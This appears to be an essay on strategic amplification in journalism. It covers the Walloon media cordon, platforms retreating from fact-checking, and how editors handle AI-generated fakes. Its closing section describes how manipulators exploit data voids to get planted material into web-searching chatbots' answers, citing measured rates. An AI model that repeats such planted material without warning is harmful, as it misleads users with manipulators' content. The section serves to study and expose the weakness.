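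An editor can investigate a killer thoroughly without making him famous. The *Hartford Courant* spent five years in court to obtain the Sandy Hook gunman's journals. Its report named him in the headline but led with a picture of the school's sign, and it described his spreadsheet of earlier killers without reproducing it. No Notoriety's rules would allow nearly all of this. A blanket ban on names would have made such work harder.

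### Can competitors hold back together?

The technology journalist Casey Newton has objected that competing outlets will not coordinate. New Zealand's main publishers did, but only for a single trial, and their editors were surprised. Paul Thompson, head of the public broadcaster RNZ, told Nieman Lab that getting them to agree was normally "like herding cats".

For decades, broadcasters in French-speaking Belgium have kept a broader agreement, known as the *cordon sanitaire médiatique*, to deny live airtime to parties they judge hostile to democracy. *The Curious Case of Belgium* (de Jonge, 2020) traces it to 1991, when the far-right party now called Vlaams Belang broke through in Dutch-speaking Flanders and won seats on the board of the Flemish public broadcaster. RTBF, the French-language public broadcaster, wrote guidelines to prevent this in Wallonia, the French-speaking south.

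RTBF then had to defend the guidelines in court. It refused airtime to the Belgian National Front before the 1994 elections, and the party sued. RTBF lost most of the cases because it had too little evidence that the party was racist, so its staff began searching party publications for passages that conflicted with European human rights law. In 1999 the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court, upheld the right to refuse airtime. The rule later became binding on broadcasters during election campaigns, and most editors follow it all year. Letting the broadcaster decide is a reasonable answer to Morris's question, because the broadcaster must produce evidence and the excluded party can sue.

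The cordon also allows reporting. In January 2025, according to IPS Journal, RTBF delayed its live coverage of Trump's inauguration by two minutes so that journalists could check his speech and add context. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that an RTBF news editor told a television magazine this was "not about censorship". Viewers still got the speech, with an explanation, so the delayed broadcast was much closer to strategic amplification than to silence.

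Vlaams Belang won 24% of the vote in the Flemish parliamentary election of 2004 and 18.5% in Flanders in 2019, while the National Front never got more than 2.3% in a federal election. Greater tolerance among Walloon voters does not explain the gap, since surveys found them, if anything, more hostile to Islam than Flemish voters.

But the cordon was only one difference between the regions. Wallonia's Socialist Party kept the loyalty of many working-class voters, its mainstream parties refused to work with the far right, and the National Front was small, quarrelsome and badly run. De Jonge's evidence, drawn from existing research and 18 interviews with journalists and party leaders, cannot separate these causes. The lack of airtime may have kept the National Front weak, but the ban may also have been easy to maintain because the party was already weak.

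Events in Flanders suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. Flemish editors had also treated Vlaams Belang differently from other parties, but informally. Their consensus broke down in 2004, after the party's conviction for racism led it to change its name. The newspaper *De Standaard* printed an opinion piece by one of the party's leaders, and competitors followed. Several journalists told de Jonge that shutting out such a large party had become unsustainable.

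De Jonge doubts that a country could copy the Walloon model once the far right has broken through there. Newton's objection therefore holds in most places where editors would now want a cordon, including the United States, which has far more competing outlets and no regulator that could impose a cordon on them.

### Platforms

Donovan and boyd included technology companies in their proposal because platforms and news organisations are "isomorphically intertwined", meaning that both spread information and should answer for it. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Media can help fight misinformation, says Harvard’s Joan Donovan* (2019), Donovan called on platforms to remove accounts that harass people and use hate speech to silence others. She argued that YouTube's algorithms and advertising model had helped such people find audiences, and that these people "would not have grown this popular without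 the platform's consent".

Donovan also wanted proof that the companies were acting. In May 2019 Google, Facebook and Twitter joined several governments in signing the Christchurch Call, a pledge to act against online extremism. She objected that the pledge contained no benchmarks for measuring progress and no data that outsiders could audit.

Facebook already had a programme similar to what Donovan and boyd proposed. Independent fact-checkers rated posts, and the company showed those they rated false to fewer people. In January 2025 its owner, Meta, announced that it would end the programme in the United States and rely on notes that users write and rate. Mark Zuckerberg, who had the power to decide as Meta's chief executive, said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. His objection, like Morris's, was about who decides.

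Other companies also retreated. Google had apparently dropped its warning for unreliable search results the previous August. In September 2025 YouTube said creators it had banned under old rules on COVID-19 and election misinformation could apply to return.

Meta's change matters most for strategic amplification because fact-checkers' ratings often reduced a post's distribution, and the company said that users' notes would not. Users may add a note saying that a post is false while Facebook's ranking system keeps showing it to as many people as before.

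## What does the argument imply for AI-generated content?

The abstract of "Stop the Presses?" does not mention generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. The article came out three years before ChatGPT, and one of the best-known political fakes of 2019, the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, needed no AI. Most of what strategic amplification implies for AI therefore has to be inferred. But Donovan has since given her view of AI fakes, and researchers have tested how chatbots handle the data voids that boyd helped to describe.

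### Banal fakes

Donovan discussed AI-generated content on a panel for local reporters at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence in Journalism* (2024), she calls the danger "much more banal" than a fake film of the White House blowing up. Her example was a picture of the singer Katy Perry at the Met Gala, which Perry had not attended. Donovan expected many small, everyday falsehoods like this one.

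Amy Webb, a professional forecaster on the same panel, was more worried about a "deepfake event". A deepfake is realistic media, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Webb imagined someone using an automated system to flood the internet with 10,000 images of a bombing. Donovan answered that this was already happening, with AI images of children in the rubble of Gaza, and told Webb that she was "hyping an event". Donovan said that every disinformation campaign is an event with a history, so reporters should look for where an image first appeared and ask who posted it.

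Donovan had made a similar argument before. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) cites her 2019 report with Britt Paris, *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, among works that criticise people for treating deepfakes as an unprecedented threat that only technology can solve.

Much of what has circulated since is banal. Recent checks by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, include AI videos of an army convoy on a British street at night and a large St George's flag hanging from scaffolding. But the fakes that followed the American strikes on Iran in early 2026 were not banal. Realistic videos of invented events spread widely on X and other platforms, as Mother Jones (2026) reported. Webb was describing a single actor producing many kinds of false material almost at once, so fakes by many unconnected people would not qualify. Donovan was right that floods of fakes need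 no special name, but they can still do a lot of damage in a war.

AI-generated content also damages trust in real pictures. Donovan warned the reporters about the "liar's dividend", the legal scholar Danielle Citron's term for the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), which is about that war, says generative AI gives every side the chance to trade "documented reality for permanent doubt".

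A smaller case shows why the first source matters. In July 2026 the office of Senator Mitch McConnell released a photograph of him with a newspaper, to show that he was ill but not dead or in a coma. Dan Kennedy reported on his news-business blog, Media Nation, that people online insisted the newspaper was months old, and that someone circulated a copy of the photograph in which McConnell had an extra finger, as proof that AI had made it. The original showed no extra finger, and the newspaper was that day's *Washington Post* sports section.

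The standard advice in 2024 was to count fingers, which would have led a careful reader to the wrong answer about this picture. Donovan had described that advice to the panel but expected it to become outdated, since people were already cleaning up AI images by hand. Tracing the picture back to McConnell's office would have settled the question. Donovan also suggested checking a file's metadata and told reporters that missing metadata was a sign of a fake. That check is less reliable than she made it sound, because social media platforms routinely strip metadata from genuine photographs too.

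### When should a newsroom report a fake?

At the start of 2025 Full Fact predicted that AI would be a "relatively small part of the misinformation picture". By October 2026 AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026). Full Fact chooses what to check, so this figure doesn't measure AI's share of all misinformation. The change is still large, and an editor who tried to debunk every fake would have no time for anything else.

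Many of them would not be worth the trouble. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026, which people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times. For each one the researchers asked what it could lead to, in eight fields:

- social unrest or vigilante violence
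- abuse serious enough to affect someone's health or behaviour
- financial loss through scams and hoaxes
- damage to individual or public health
- people's dealings with the police and the courts
- attitudes that shape climate policy
- belief in conspiracy theories that could cause harm
- wider social and political attitudes

They judged that 94 of the 112 gave a substantially false or misleading impression, but that only 46, or 41%, had a real potential to cause any of the eight harms. An editor who reports a fake only because it is fake will therefore often publicize something harmless. The sample was not random, so we can't assume the 41% holds for AI fakes in general. They also classified each fake by what it could do, which is easier to judge than what it did.

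An editor could use Full Fact's categories alongside First Draft's tipping point, although Full Fact does not propose this. The tipping point concerns how far a fake has already spread, while the categories concern what harm it might do. A video of a flag can spread widely without hurting anyone, while a scam that uses a doctor's face may reach only a few thousand people and still deserve a story, because some of them will lose money.

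Both tests work poorly on the kind of fake that worried Donovan most. Full Fact recently checked an AI video of a police officer trying to stop protesters from filming coaches that carried migrants. A single clip like this probably changes few minds, so an editor would reasonably ignore it. But hundreds of them might change how people see the police. Full Fact's model does include the cumulative effect of repeated exposure, but an editor who judges each item separately will miss it. It is probably better to report on who makes such videos, how many there are, and what their makers gain, because that gives readers useful information without promoting any particular clip.

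An editor who decides to cover a fake must still decide whether to show it. Matt Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, covered pictures of the president that were already on Threads, X and Instagram. His outlet, Gizmodo, printed them and captioned them as AI-generated. Two free detection tools, one of them among the top Google results, had classified the pictures as real, one with a score of 93%. A more reliable tool detected an invisible watermark from OpenAI's software.

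That was a good reason to publish. Readers who tried to check for themselves could easily have got the wrong answer, and the article explained why. The headline was less successful. It opened with a correction, much as *The Washington Post*'s Pelosi headline had opened with "Faked", but it corrected only who was in the pictures, and the second half left open whether they were real. Anyone who read only the headline learned of a rumour about a named woman but not that the pictures were fake.

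Anyone can also crop off a caption, but a label across the picture itself is harder to remove. If a sentence can convey everything a fake does, describing it in words is safer still, and Full Fact's one-line summaries show how little the reader loses. Mehtab Khan, a legal scholar on the 2024 panel, said some news outlets and platforms had started to disclose or label AI content. She called the practice haphazard and wanted some form of it to be compulsory.

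### When the White House posts the fake

In January 2026 Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The official White House account then posted an altered version that showed Levy Armstrong in tears. When people objected, the deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, wrote that the "memes will continue" (Fortune, *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, 2026).

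The tipping point doesn't help here, because the White House already has an enormous audience. A newspaper couldn't reasonably stay silent about a government that doctors a picture of a woman under arrest. But coverage also helped such a post work. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, told the Associated Press (in a report Fortune published) that a fierce reaction helps an image go viral. In 2018, boyd described a similar routine, but here the spectacle came from an official account.

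After the 2024 election, Donovan told the free-expression group PEN America that Trump and his allies had stopped relying on anonymous accounts and now spread disinformation openly. She did not discuss AI. She advised journalists to "stay close to the facts", which is sound but too general for a picture editor deciding what to print.

Strategic amplification suggests a more definite answer, although Donovan and boyd did not address such a case in their abstract. The news is that the White House altered the photograph, so the headline should say so. The original is available and can illustrate the story, and a sentence can describe the tears. Readers then cannot see how convincing the alteration was, which matters because part of the complaint is that it looked genuine. An editor concerned about this could print both versions with "altered" across the false one, but each newspaper that prints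 the false version humiliates a real person again.

Trump's other AI pictures are an easier case because hardly anyone will mistake them for photographs. By the time Prospect wrote about them, he had posted 28 AI images and videos since his election, including portraits of himself as a king and as the pope. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell, told the Associated Press that calling the arrest picture a meme seemed to be an attempt to pass it off as the same kind of joke.

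### Uses that do not depend on deception

*Generative Propaganda* is the main evidence against treating political AI as mainly a way to fool people. Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to people trying to counter manipulation, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to people who made political content, including influencers and consultants.

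Fact-checkers and journalists in both countries had expected deepfakes that attacked candidates but saw relatively few. Much of the AI content in India promoted a candidate. Its makers often made the use of AI obvious, with a label or a cartoonish style, to reduce their legal risk and protect their reputations. Daepp and colleagues concluded that deception was not the main reason people used AI or the main way it had an effect.

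Consultants have a reason to tell interviewers that they persuade rather than deceive. The interviews also date from 2024, and the tools have improved much since then. But open use of AI has grown. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *The SOJC AI Notebook* that campaigns and outside groups spent about $187 million on nearly 300 AI-made or AI-enhanced advertisements in the 2026 American midterms. That figure does not measure how many of the advertisements misled anyone.

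Daepp and colleagues thought the greater risk was that AI would make influence campaigns more efficient. AI lets a small team work in many languages, turn text into audio or video, and reword one message so many times that neither people nor software detect the repetition. Fact-checkers in Taiwan worried less about any single lie than about campaigns that made an opinion look more common than it was. The Storm-1516 campaign had to pay influencers to get people talking, and AI could make part of that work much cheaper.

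AI can also help get material past editors. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 invented stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operatives had used ChatGPT to create the reporters and write their copy. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, one of the researchers who studied Storm-1516, said the copy was authentic enough that legitimate outlets published some of it.

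In boyd's examples, manipulators needed a reporter to cover their story. Here they acted as the reporter themselves. Editorial discretion does not protect against this, because an editor who believes a freelance article is genuine sees no reason to withhold it. The remedy is the older practice of phoning contributors to find out who they are. Small outlets, which the Iranian operatives targeted, have the fewest people to do this.

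### Chatbots and data voids

Radcliffe calls chatbots "the new gatekeepers". In 2024, Donovan told the CFR panel that people were using AI to plant conversations about products on Reddit so that chatbots would mention those products in their answers.

A chatbot that searches the web turns the user's question into search queries, retrieves some of the resulting pages, and writes an answer from them, often with links. On a popular subject it will usually find plenty of reliable pages, but if the question contains a phrase that only manipulators have written about, it may find only their pages. Someone using an ordinary search engine would see an odd collection of blogs and forums and might become suspicious, whereas the chatbot's user sees a fluent paragraph based on the same material.

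In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Material the researchers had planted appeared in 31% of answers, and when the chatbots used or cited it, they gave a warning only 26.8% of the time. The questions were about subjects with little reliable coverage, so the rate for ordinary questions is presumably far lower. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly, and the three chatbots did not differ much, so users gain little protection from rewording a question or switching between them.

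The same weakness may explain some of the Russian propaganda in chatbot answers. Alyukov and colleagues, cited by Guerra and colleagues, traced the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites in several chatbots' answers to data voids. Another theory is that Russia has flooded the web with so many pages that chatbots cannot avoid them. If Alyukov and colleagues are right, the number of propaganda pages matters less than the lack of better sources.

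This creates a problem for strategic silence, although that is an inference. Suppose every reliable outlet leaves out a new term, as boyd wanted reporters to do with "incel". The omission protects readers who haven't heard the term, but people who hear it elsewhere and ask a chatbot will get an answer based on whatever recruiters have written.

Newsrooms can partly avoid this problem by separating publication from promotion. A reporter can write a plain explanation of the term for anyone who searches for it, while the editor keeps the article off the front page and out of phone alerts. This exposes few new people to the message but gives chatbots a better source to find. First Draft's switch from publishing its findings to emailing them was sensible in 2017 but looks worse now, because it would have left little for a chatbot to retrieve.

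However, publishing does not always fix chatbots' answers. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. The chatbots gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the subjects. A reliable page can help only if the chatbot retrieves it and gives it enough weight, and newsrooms do not control either step.

Chatbots also make mistakes that no article could prevent. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected well-known election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. One reason for the difference may be that thousands of pages debunk the conspiracy theories, while nobody has yet written about an image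 that appeared an hour ago. Grok, the chatbot built into X, called AI-generated videos real after the strikes on Iran, according to Mother Jones, and mistook genuine film of a protest in Boston for footage from 2017, according to Prospect.

Donovan and boyd's case for holding platform companies responsible applies at least as well to a company whose chatbot writes the answer itself. At a minimum, such a company should make its chatbot tell users when it has found only a few unfamiliar pages on a subject. Guerra and colleagues found that chatbots already give warnings some of the time, so the companies know how to produce them.
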